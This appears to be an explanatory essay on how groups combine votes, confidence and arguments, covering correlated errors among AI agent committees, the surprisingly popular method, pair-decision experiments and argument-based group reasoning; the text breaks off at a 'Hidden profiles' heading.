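Suppose one question in ten has a wrong answer that fools nearly everyone. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right on the other nine questions but also more likely to be wrong on that one, so the majority's error rate can't fall below about 10% however many people vote.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, work out this floor for errors that are correlated to some degree on every question. Their agents approve or reject proposals, and in terms of correct votes the model works as follows. On each case, agent i has a score

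score = √ρ × W + √(1−ρ) × εᵢ

where W is the same for every agent and εᵢ is the agent's own. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The agent votes correctly if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), the cutoff that makes it right with probability p. (Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.) The number ρ, which Li and Hai call the latent correlation, measures how much of the score the agents have in common.

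In a very large committee the individual parts cancel out. More than half the agents are then right exactly when √ρ × W is below the cutoff, and the majority is wrong with probability

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

This is above zero whenever ρ is above zero. If agents are right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, one agent is wrong 20% of the time, three voting together about 17%, and an unlimited number about 14%. The first two extra agents bring about half of the improvement that voting can bring. If errors were independent, three agents voting together would be wrong 10.4% of the time, and by the jury theorem, adding more agents would bring the error rate towards zero.

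To measure ρ, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models checked claims against evidence, looked for planted arithmetic mistakes in worked solutions, reviewed programs for bugs and judged whether answers to trick questions were true. Among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. Repeated votes from the same model, with some randomness in its answers, had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three hardly helped. When eleven of the open-weight models reasoned step by step before voting, their errors on bad cases became less correlated, most clearly in fact-checking and on the trick questions. Li and Hai found no clear change for eight commercial models.

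For an agent that is right 80% of the time, they estimate that between 21% and 90% of its error would remain even with unlimited votes, leaving an error rate of about 4% to 18%. The range is wide because it covers correlations from 0.24 to 0.85, the 5th to 95th percentiles of those they measured between pairs.

The estimate is a rough guide to how much correlation reduces a majority's accuracy, because it rests on strong assumptions. Every agent in the model is equally competent and better than chance, every pair has the same correlation, and a single normally distributed factor accounts for all the dependence. Without that last assumption, pairwise correlation would not generally determine the majority's accuracy, as the ten-question arrangements show. Li and Hai also had to leave out pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because they couldn't estimate a stable correlation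 for them. They note that a mixed committee has no definite limit until someone specifies which models join as it grows.

Their real committees improved modestly with size. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced the combined rate of wrong approvals and wrong rejections by roughly 21% in fact-checking, 13% in code review and 11% on the trick questions. On the arithmetic task, where many of the small models were close to guessing, that rate rose by about 3%.

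Correlation has a different effect under the unanimity rule. If three members each judge good and bad proposals correctly 80% of the time and err independently, they approve 0.8% of bad proposals and 51% of good ones. With ρ at 0.6, those figures become about 6% and 63%. The group approves many more bad proposals but blocks fewer good ones, and if half of all proposals are good, its overall accuracy rises from 75% to about 79%. Accuracy rises because the more alike the members are, the closer any voting rule comes to asking just one of them, and one member alone would be right 80% of the time.

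Members may also share errors more on bad proposals than on good ones. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by all but one. In their example of nine agents, a 9–0 vote in favour is more likely than an 8–1 vote to result from a shared error on a bad proposal.

### When an expert beats the group

Shared errors are most damaging when they make weak members vote as a bloc. The group with competences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 is right 79.2% of the time under majority rule if errors are independent. If the two weaker members always vote alike, they outvote the strongest member in every disagreement, and group accuracy falls to 0.6, the level of the weakest member.

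Log-odds weights don't prevent this in a larger group. Each vote from a member who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5, so six such votes together multiply them by 11.4 and override the expert's vote, which multiplies them by 9. But if the six always vote alike, their votes provide only as much evidence as one, and the group is again right 60% of the time.

Lundberg, in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions*, proves a general version. For any expert and any class of less competent colleagues who are still better than chance, there is some group size and some form of dependence for which a group that treats the votes as independent is right less often, and wrong more often, than the expert alone. Lundberg concludes that a cautious authority should leave important decisions to experts. But the proof shows only that such a case exists for every expert, not that it is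 common in real groups.

Lundberg, however, proves a limit on how often a group errs if it knows exactly how its members' votes depend on each other and applies Bayes' rule to the whole set of votes. If the best member has competence p, the group favours the wrong answer with probability at most 1−p and has no preference with probability at most 2(1−p). With a 0.9 expert, it is wrong at most 10% of the time and undecided at most 20%. This holds for any group size and any form of dependence, provided the two answers are equally likely beforehand and swapping the correct answer swaps the pattern of votes.

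The group could always copy the expert, and no rule makes fewer errors than Bayes' rule, so a group using Bayes' rule errs no more often than the expert, whose error rate is 1−p. If the group tosses a coin when undecided, its error rate is the chance of favouring the wrong answer plus half the chance of being undecided. Both of Lundberg's limits follow because this sum can't exceed 1−p.

An expert's presence therefore bounds the group's error, but adding members may still not make the group more accurate. Lundberg describes a "sea of noise" in which every member is better than chance and no two have quite the same evidence, yet only a unanimous vote carries any information. In the most extreme version, where each member is right 60% of the time, a very large group that reasons perfectly is right 20% of the time, undecided 80% of the time and never wrong. If it tosses a coin when undecided,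 it is right 60% of the time, the same as one member, and a majority vote does no better.

Dependence between votes can also help. In another of Lundberg's examples, the votes of three members who are each right less than half the time can together determine the right answer with certainty. Suppose each is right 40% of the time, and on every question either all three are right (10% of the time) or exactly one is (90%). The number of correct votes is then always odd, so the answer is yes if an odd number of members vote yes, and no if an even number do. Majority rule would be right only 10% of the time. This is the pattern of failure again, and the same odd-or-even rule would have got all ten questions right in the second table above. Even the votes that mislead a majority most badly can be enough for a perfect decision, but only if whoever combines them knows the pattern.

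### Surprisingly popular answers

Groups rarely know how their votes depend on each other, but members often have some idea of what the others will say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge to choose an answer. Each member gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that got more votes than the members predicted on average, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

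One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said "yes" because Philadelphia is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said "no" expected to be in the minority, since they could guess that people who hadn't heard of Harrisburg would say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" was therefore so high that the actual vote fell short of it, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. When the same people judged whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" got more votes than they had predicted, so the method kept the majority's correct answer.

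In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts this with the usual view that crowd errors are noise. On his account, some evidence is widely known and other evidence is concentrated in small groups. A majority vote counts the widely known evidence once for each person who has it.

Asking people how confident they are would not replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions, answered by people who reason perfectly. On both, two thirds vote yes with a confidence of 2/3, and one third vote no with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because people expect on average that about 81% will vote yes on the first and about 42% on the second, while 67% actually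 do on each.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they measured confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It did best on state capitals, where it cut errors by 48%. On general knowledge it cut them by only 14%, because people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, and the method can seldom overturn a majority when they do.

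The art prices show a subtler shared error. Most artworks are cheap, so a person who doesn't recognise a work sensibly guesses a low price. When many people do this, a majority vote counts the same assumption many times. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

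The method has been proven to always find the best answer the evidence allows, but the proof assumes a large group whose members reason by Bayes' rule and know how people would vote if each answer were the true one. Real people don't have to meet this standard fully. Someone who finds the prediction too hard and guesses an even split only pulls the result back towards the majority's answer. But at least some members must have the decisive evidence. If nobody on the panel had heard of Harrisburg, the predictions could not have revealed it, and if the available evidence is misleading, the method can pick a wrong answer.

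Members must also be honest, since anyone who wants an answer to win can make it look surprisingly popular by predicting very few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out more common than the group predicted.

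## Members who exchange answers and confidence

When two people vote and disagree, they can do no better from their votes alone than to follow the more competent one. Suppose both are right 60% of the time and err independently. They disagree on 48% of questions, and if they settle these by coin toss, the pair is still right 60% of the time. Suppose they instead share how confident they are and follow the more confident one. If that person is always right when they disagree, the pair is right 84% of the time. If that person is always wrong, the pair is right only 36% of the time, well below either member alone.

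### Experiments on pairs

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how well people do this in practice. Two people watched two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display was a ring of six striped patches, and one patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display had the odd patch, and then both saw each other's answers. If they disagreed, they discussed it until they settled on a joint answer.

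The researchers varied how much the odd patch stood out and measured how sharply each person's answers separated the two possibilities, which is the person's *sensitivity*. Sensitivity serves as the measure of competence when questions vary in difficulty, because the more sensitive of two people is right more often at every level of difficulty, provided neither favours one answer.

| Experiment | Pairs | Set-up | Pair compared with its better member |
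|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Discussion, then feedback on who was right | More sensitive |
| 2 | 11 | The same, with visual noise secretly added for one, both or neither | More sensitive if both saw equally well, no reliable gain if not |
| 3 | 14 | Feedback but no discussion | No more sensitive |
| 4 | 11 | Discussion but no feedback | More sensitive |

In the third experiment, a computer picked one member of the pair at random to decide, and that person knew only the two answers. Feedback let the pair learn who was generally more accurate, but not who was right on the current trial. The fourth experiment is more surprising because its pairs never found out whether any answer was correct. Feedback does seem to help pairs benefit sooner. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes another study in which pairs without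 feedback gained nothing at first but caught up with practice.

### Models of a pair's sensitivity

Bahrami and colleagues compared these results with several models of what the two people tell each other. In the simplest useful model, the pair learn which of them is better and always follow that person, so the pair's sensitivity equals the better member's.

The other two models need a little more detail. Suppose each person's impression of the contrast difference is the true difference c plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and let sensitivity s be 1/σ. A person's confidence is their impression divided by σ, with a positive sign for one answer and a negative sign for the other. It follows that

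confidence = s × c + noise of standard deviation 1

In the confidence-sharing model, the pair adds the two confidences and goes with the sign of the total, so the more confident person wins any disagreement. The signals add up to (s₁+s₂) × c. If the two people's noise is independent, its total has a standard deviation of √2, so

pair's sensitivity = (s₁+s₂)/√2

The full-pooling model, which Sorkin and colleagues proposed in 2001, assumes that people can convey their impression and its reliability separately. The pair can then multiply each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding, which gives

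pair's sensitivity = √(s₁²+s₂²)

This is never below the better member's sensitivity. Confidence sharing can fall below it, because a weak member's confidence contains as much noise as a strong member's but less signal. Adding it multiplies the noise by √2, so it helps only if it multiplies the signal by more than that. The weaker member therefore needs more than √2−1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity.

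However, the pair always beats its weaker member. The sum s₁+s₂ is at least twice the weaker member's sensitivity, so dividing it by √2 leaves at least 1.41 times that sensitivity.

Take questions hard enough that the better member is right 84.1% of the time, and set that member's sensitivity to 1. The table gives accuracy with a partner on each side of the line:

| | Partner's sensitivity 0.8 | Partner's sensitivity 0.2 |
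|---|---|---|
| Weaker member alone | 78.8% | 57.9% |
| Better member alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Confidence sharing | 89.8% | 80.2% |
| Full pooling | 90.0% | 84.6% |

Sharing confidence gives the pair a sensitivity of 1.27 (1.8/√2) with the stronger partner, which is almost as good as full pooling. The pair's sensitivity falls to 0.85 (1.2/√2) with the weaker partner, which is worse than the better member would do alone.

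The first experiment couldn't distinguish between the two sharing models because its pairs were too evenly matched. In the second, unequal pairs performed well below the level predicted by full pooling, and their results fitted the confidence-sharing model. Most pairs below the 41% line did worse than their better member. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may have exchanged more than confidence and used the extra information badly, though they never heard any participant describe contrast and reliability separately.

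### When confidence misleads

In this model, it is hard to make a pair less sensitive than its weaker member. If both people's noise is identical, the pair's sensitivity is the average of theirs. If the weaker member overstates their confidence by a factor of k, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + k × s₂)/√(1+k²), where s₂ is the weaker member's sensitivity. As k grows, this falls towards s₂ but never below it, so an extremely overconfident weaker member can cancel almost all the benefit of having a stronger partner.

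People only partly correct for an adviser's overconfidence. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, they relied too much on advisers who were generally overconfident, and too little on changes in an adviser's confidence from one question to the next, even though these changes were highly informative.

A pair can do worse than either of its members if people are more confident when they are wrong, as in the 36% case above. This is likely on questions like the one about Philadelphia, where people who are wrong may see no reason to doubt their answer. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews experiments by Koriat in which people kept trusting confidence when it was misleading, and pairs did worse than individuals.

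When confidence is a good guide, the pair may not need to meet. *Does interaction matter?* describes an earlier finding that taking the more confident person's answer can beat both members, even if they never interact.

### Larger groups

*Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011) extends the models to n members. Under confidence sharing, the group's sensitivity is √n times the members' average, and therefore at least √n times the weakest member's. On hard questions, majority voting gives about 0.8√n times the average. With nine equally sensitive members, voting multiplies sensitivity on these questions by about 2.5 and confidence sharing by 3. Most of the gain comes from having several independent opinions, and sharing confidence adds less.

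The best member should decide alone only if their sensitivity is more than √n times the group's average. If the other n−1 members are equally sensitive, the best member must be more than (√n + 1) times as sensitive as each of them. This threshold is 2.41 times in a pair, which matches the earlier 41% line, and 4 times in a group of nine.

By the same formula, adding a third person to two equal members improves the group if that person has more than about 45% of their sensitivity. This threshold rises towards half the existing members' average as the group grows, so even a large group can improve by adding fairly weak members.

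These results assume that all members combine their confidence at once. Migdał and colleagues also consider groups in which only two parties can confer at a time. If members pair up, and the pairs then confer with other pairs, and so on, the group is as sensitive as if everyone had conferred at once. If members instead join a single growing group one by one, its sensitivity never exceeds 2.41 times the average member's, however many join. Each newcomer's confidence counts as much as that of the whole group so far, even though near that limit an average newcomer has only about 41% of the group's sensitivity.

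According to Bahrami and colleagues, Sorkin's groups outperformed their members, but their performance rose more slowly with group size than full pooling predicts.

### Equality bias

Sharing confidence works poorly when two people differ in competence, because it gives their confidence equal weight. They could correct this by learning who is better and giving the other's confidence less weight, but people seem reluctant to do so.

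Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, ran a similar visual task with 49 pairs of men in Denmark, Iran and China. Each pair answered 256 questions and stated their confidence. When the two members disagreed, the experimenters picked one at random to make the final decision.

*Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that the better member was right in about 70% of disagreements, yet gave way more than 40% of the time. Weaker members gave way only about half the time. According to the article, the better member should logically give way 30% of the time, but this works only if they can tell which 30% of disagreements they are wrong about. Otherwise, the pair would do best to always side with the better member, and would be right 70% of the time. If members had given way at random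 at the reported rates, the joint decision would have been right only about 52% of the time. They probably did better than that because they could see each other's confidence.

The bias persisted when the researchers showed people how well each of them was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker member, and when they paid for correct answers. It didn't differ significantly between the three countries. Bahrami, the senior author, suggests that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes or avoid excluding their partner. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which further hides differences in ability.

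Compared with full pooling, giving both people's confidence equal weight lowers accuracy more when the pair is more unequal. In the table above, the loss is 0.2 percentage points with the stronger partner and 4.4 with the weaker one.

Conversation may be part of the reason some pairs do worse than their better member. In their 2012 paper, Bahrami and colleagues gave one member of each pair a consistently noisier view and told both after every question who had been right. Pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better member. Other pairs, who couldn't talk and only saw each other's confidence on a five-step scale, did as well as their better member. Sharing only confidence had no such advantage for pairs with equally clear views. Talking worked well for them, and having to use the scale as well as talk reduced the gain.

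### Consensus through repeated voting

Ideal reasoners could manage without even a confidence scale. *Making Consensus Tractable* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) studies a group whose members vote in public, see the result and vote again until they all agree. The members never state their evidence or confidence. But they vote truthfully, know how reliable everyone's evidence is and apply Bayes' rule exactly, so they can infer a good deal from who changes their vote and who doesn't.

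In one of their examples, a committee must decide whether to hire a candidate who is as likely to be good as bad. Each member interviews the candidate and gets a private score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for a good candidate or −1 for a bad one. A member who votes by the sign of the score is right 84% of the time, so the others can treat a first vote as evidence of 5.3 to 1 for that choice. Suppose member A gets a score of 2, while B and C get −0.5 each.

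1. A votes to hire, and B and C vote to reject.
2. A's own score favours hiring by 55 to 1, and the two votes against it are worth 28 to 1, so A votes to hire again. B sees that A's and C's votes cancel out, so B sticks to rejection, and C does the same.
3. B and C can work out that A would have given way with any score below 1.67. Scores above that are 66 times as common with good candidates as with bad ones. For B, this outweighs B's own score and C's vote, which together are worth 14 to 1 against. C reasons likewise, and all three vote to hire.

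Hiring the candidate is the right conclusion from the evidence, since the three scores together favour it by 7.4 to 1. A single majority vote would have rejected the candidate.

Mossel and Tamuz prove that such a group always reaches unanimity and that no member's chance of voting correctly falls from one round to the next. In a large enough group of n members, the probability that anyone is still wrong at the second vote is below e^(−Cn), where the constant C depends on how informative the evidence is. This bound falls exponentially with group size, so doubling the group squares it, for example from 10% to 1%.

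This group can require unanimity without being held to its weakest member's level, because its members vote again after a split. A member whose own evidence pointed the wrong way can learn from the others before the decision is final. If each member voted only once, the group would be held to its weakest member's level, because any objection would block a good proposal. When everyone agrees, the group's decision is the same as every member's last vote, so it is exactly as accurate as the best member's last vote. That member's accuracy never fell along the way, so the group is at least as accurate as its best member was alone.

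A second vote can let a group exceed the weakest-member bound. In another of Mossel and Tamuz's examples, a good candidate impresses each interviewer 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. If half the candidates are good, an interviewer alone is right 65% of the time. A majority vote of nine interviewers is right only 63% of the time, because most bad candidates impress most of the committee. After seeing the first vote, all nine know that a candidate who impressed fewer than seven of them is probably bad, and their second vote is right 86% of the time.

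Even these ideal members don't always reach the decision that someone who saw all their evidence would make, and sometimes they learn nothing from each other. Suppose 90% of candidates are good and each member's evidence is right only 51% of the time. Every member votes to hire regardless of their evidence, so the votes reveal nothing, and the group is right 90% of the time however large it is. If members stated their exact confidence instead, small differences in confidence would reveal everyone's evidence at once.

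*Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022) gives a more extreme case of how much the available messages matter. Ann and Bob each know that a number is 3 or 4, and Carol knows that it is a multiple of 4. If they all say what they know, they learn at once that it is 4. If each must say "I don't know" until certain of the number, they need infinitely many exchanges to find it.

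## Members who can check each other's reasoning

When people discuss a question, they can exchange reasons as well as answers and confidence. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, and someone who missed it can confirm it in seconds by adding $0.05 and $1.05.

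A member's competence doesn't measure how often they recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. Let *reception* be the probability that a member who is wrong becomes right after seeing a correct colleague's answer and reasons. A member with low competence but high reception does a group little harm, even with a veto, because they usually accept the right proposal once they hear the argument for it. Weak members with vetoes hold a group back mainly when their reception is also low.

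### Demonstrability

Psychologists call a problem *intellective* if people can demonstrate the correct answer within a system such as arithmetic or logic. Problems at the other end of the scale, such as matters of taste, are *judgmental*. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for a correct answer to be demonstrable in a group:

1. The members agree on the system of ideas that settles the question.
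2. They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem themselves know enough about the system to recognise and accept a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
4. A member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to show the others that it is right.

The third condition requires only that the weakest members can follow a solution, not that they can find one. Most people can follow far more arguments than they could invent.

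The fourth condition rules out lucky guesses. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) point out in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that nobody can expect a person who got the answer by chance to demonstrate it to the others. Listeners can also lack motivation. In the University of Kansas's *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the management researcher Nate Meikle remarks that people may care more about pleasing their boss than about getting the right answer.

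### A propose-and-check model

This illustrative model uses invented figures. Three members, each working alone, solve a problem with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A randomly chosen member proposes an answer and argues for it, and the group adopts it if both others accept. If either refuses, the group again picks a member at random to make a fresh attempt, and repeats this until a proposal passes. Every member accepts correct arguments with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.1.

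A proposal is correct with probability (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or 0.567. On any one attempt, therefore:

- a correct proposal passes with probability 0.567 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.459;
- a wrong proposal passes with probability 0.433 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0043;
- nothing passes the rest of the time, and the group tries again.

The adopted answer is right with probability 0.459/(0.459 + 0.0043), or about 99%. This is well above the best member's 90%, even though two of the three members usually can't solve the problem and each has a veto. Here a mistaken veto only delays the answer, and the group needs just over two attempts on average.

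If members accept correct and wrong arguments equally often, their approval carries no information, and the adopted answer is right as often as a random proposal, about 57% of the time. That is the members' average competence, which is still above the weakest member's 40%.

In general, if members accept correct arguments with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

odds that the adopted answer is right = (0.567/0.433) × (a/b)²

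The square appears because two people check each proposal.

| Accept correct arguments | Accept wrong arguments | Adopted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 25% |

The group beats its best member if members accept correct arguments more than 2.6 times as readily as wrong ones. It beats its weakest member unless they accept wrong arguments more than 1.4 times as readily as correct ones. The group can therefore beat its weakest member even when members check each other's reasoning quite poorly, but misleading arguments can leave it no better than that member.

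### How much depends on independent attempts

The 99% figure assumes that members who fail can try again with the same chance of success, but people often repeat their first answer. If each member of the example group has one fixed answer, and their errors are independent, nobody has the right answer 3.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), and checking can't help in those cases. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) proves that, under any rule that picks one of the members' answers, the group's chance of being right can't exceed the chance that at least one member is right. That limit is 96.4% for this group, which reaches about 95% with the acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1.

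Shared errors lower the cap further. If the two weaker members solve the same 40% of problems, and the expert solves all of those too, at least one member has the right answer only 90% of the time. The group is then right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than the expert alone but more than twice as often as either weaker member.

Members can also make the same errors when they check. If the two members who judge a proposal always accept or reject it together, the second check adds nothing, and accuracy in the original model falls from 99% to 92%.

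### When the weaker members can't follow

Suppose the group has time for only one attempt, and the expert makes the proposal. If each of the others accepts correct arguments 90% of the time, the group adopts the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If their reception is zero, they accept a correct proposal only when they would have found the answer themselves, and the figure falls to

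0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

This is below the weakest member's 0.4, so the bound applies again. As with any veto, the bound holds even if errors are not independent, although the exact figure would change. More attempts would not help if the weakest member fails to understand the same argument every time.

The bound also depends on each of the other two members having a veto. If only one of them has to accept, the expert's correct answer passes with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.576, and the group beats its weakest member even though neither has become better at following the expert's reasoning. If both always accepted the expert's answer on trust when they couldn't follow it, the group would be right 90% of the time, but they would need to know who the expert was and would no longer be checking anything.

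A member with competence p and reception r accepts a correct proposal with probability p + (1−p) × r. In the single-attempt example with vetoes, the group does better than its weakest member once the two weaker members' reception exceeds 0.44.

There seems to be no published theorem that limits a group to its weakest member's level merely because its members can't follow one another's reasoning. The majority example shows that such a theorem would also have to assume something about the decision rule. The nearest formal result is in Crescenzi's *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (2023), which studies people who tell each other everything they know but differ in how well they reason about what others know. If one member can reproduce every inference that the others make, that member determines what the group can come to know. If no single member can, but two can between them, those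 two determine it, and the group can know more than any one member's reasoning would allow. The least able reasoner doesn't set the limit in either case. But the result concerns what people can learn from each other, and nobody in the model has to approve a decision.

Members may need only a little understanding of a problem to check each other's reasoning. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a computer model in which members propose solutions to parts of a problem and then evaluate each other's proposals. Members who know nothing about a part evaluate it erratically, so they can prevent the group from choosing an excellent proposal. The best groups had exactly one expert for each part, but the other members also knew something about it.

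### Experiments on argument

The clearest evidence that groups can do much better than most of their members comes from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its back could break the rule, while a vowel behind the 7 would.

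Trouche and colleagues summarise a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil in which 70% to 80% of participants solved the task after discussing it in small groups. People working alone solve it only 10% to 20% of the time. Voting without discussion would have made the wrong answer even more likely, since most people start with it.

Groups might achieve this without anyone following an argument, if the members who are right are also more confident and the others defer to them. Some evidence for this comes from a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, reviewed by Trouche and colleagues, in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, as did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

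To separate argument from confidence, Trouche and colleagues gave people a problem to solve alone and then a single printed argument that another participant had made for a different answer. The reader couldn't see or hear the other person, and the text contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". One experiment used the bat and ball and two similar puzzles with 42 students in Paris. The others used this problem with people recruited online: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

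| Test | Wrong at first, then adopted the right answer | Right at first, then adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball and similar puzzles | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Linda problem, one argument | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Linda problem, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Linda problem, arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

For these puzzles, reception from a single written argument is between about 0.4 and 0.5. Nearly all who changed their minds on the Linda problem could afterwards explain the right answer in their own words, so most were not just deferring. More confident people were no harder to persuade. With one argument, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers altered the question so that the argument was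 no longer valid, it persuaded only 1 of 26 people.

In the propose-and-check model, these figures would favour the wrong answer. On the Linda problem, about 90% of people began with the tempting wrong answer and would presumably have accepted an argument for it. Only about 45% would have accepted an argument for the right answer, counting the 10% who had already found it and 39% of the rest. In real groups, unlike in the model, a member who has understood the problem hardly ever accepts the wrong answer and can keep arguing for the right one. If the group has to agree, that member can also veto the wrong answer.

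Discussion was more effective than a single argument. Trouche and colleagues had 98 Swiss students solve the Linda problem alone and then in groups of three to five. Among those they analysed, 22% were right alone, and 14 of 22 groups were right after discussion. Eleven groups contained somebody who had already found the answer, and all eleven adopted it. In five of them, one person persuaded colleagues who had all agreed on the same wrong answer, and in four, no correct member was the most confident person in the group. Psychologists call this pattern, in which one member who understands the problem is enough, "truth wins". Three other groups found the answer although none of their members had found it alone.

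The record was not quite perfect, since the researchers excluded one group from it. That group had a correct member but decided that "married" and "not married" don't cover every case, since people can be widowed or in civil unions.

Ten- and eleven-year-olds showed the same pattern on two of three arithmetic problems, where 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. On the third, a version of the horse trade from Steiner's table that used stamps instead of horses, only 8 of 13 such groups did. Groups often adopted a confident child's wrong answer. The problem is easy enough to explain, so trouble recognizing a correct argument may not be the whole reason. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. They also cite a study by Aramovich and Larson, in which people who alone had the right answer but were unsure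 of it often kept quiet.

Argument can even make a group's answers worse when no member has the necessary concepts. In a 1993 study that Trouche and colleagues describe, discussing a problem that depends on the difference between ordinary and angular speed lowered the performance of 13-year-olds. The children probably had good reasons for the wrong answer, given the physics they knew. Their groups didn't meet the first of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, because the children didn't share a system of ideas that could settle the question.

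Seeing a correct answer helps much less than hearing the reasons for it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive solution. The right answer spread when people could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers.

### Groups that beat their best member

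If the truth merely wins, a group does as well as its best member on each question. In Laughlin's later experiments, groups did better than that. The experiments used letters-to-numbers problems, in which the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. The solvers try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose a sum such as A + B and learn its result in letters, then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right.

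*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) compared people working alone with groups of two to five. Groups of three to five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex sums. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately.

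Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, used the same task with 90 students: 30 working alone, 15 pairs and 10 groups of three. They sorted the students who had worked alone into sets of three to see how well the best, middle and worst of each set had done.

| Solver | Average trials needed |
|---|---|
| Groups of three | 6.7 |
| Best of three individuals | 8.5 |
| Second-best | 9.9 |
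| Worst | 10.6 |

The task suits groups because members can check a proposal by logic before spending a trial on it. Sixty per cent of the lone students proposed a sum that gave them no new information because they had already tried it in some form, compared with 53% of pairs and 20% of groups of three. With so few groups, this difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that members of larger groups caught each other's mistakes.

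Groups of three also seemed to make better use of a single member who was good at mathematics, while pairs with one such member did no better than pairs with none. This evidence is weak because only four groups of three and nine pairs had one such member. A third person may help by breaking ties or by asking for reasons when the other two would have accepted a claim unchallenged. Wiley mentions an earlier study in which pairs of students often passively accepted each other's statements.

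Groups may find it easier to reject wrong ideas than to recognise right ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked four-person groups to work out hidden rules from examples. The groups did as well as the second-best of four individuals at finding correct rules, and as well as the best at avoiding rules that didn't fit the evidence. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, but any number of examples can fit both the correct rule and several wrong ones. So a member who has found the correct rule may need someone else to support it, but can refute a wrong one alone.

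### Hidden profiles

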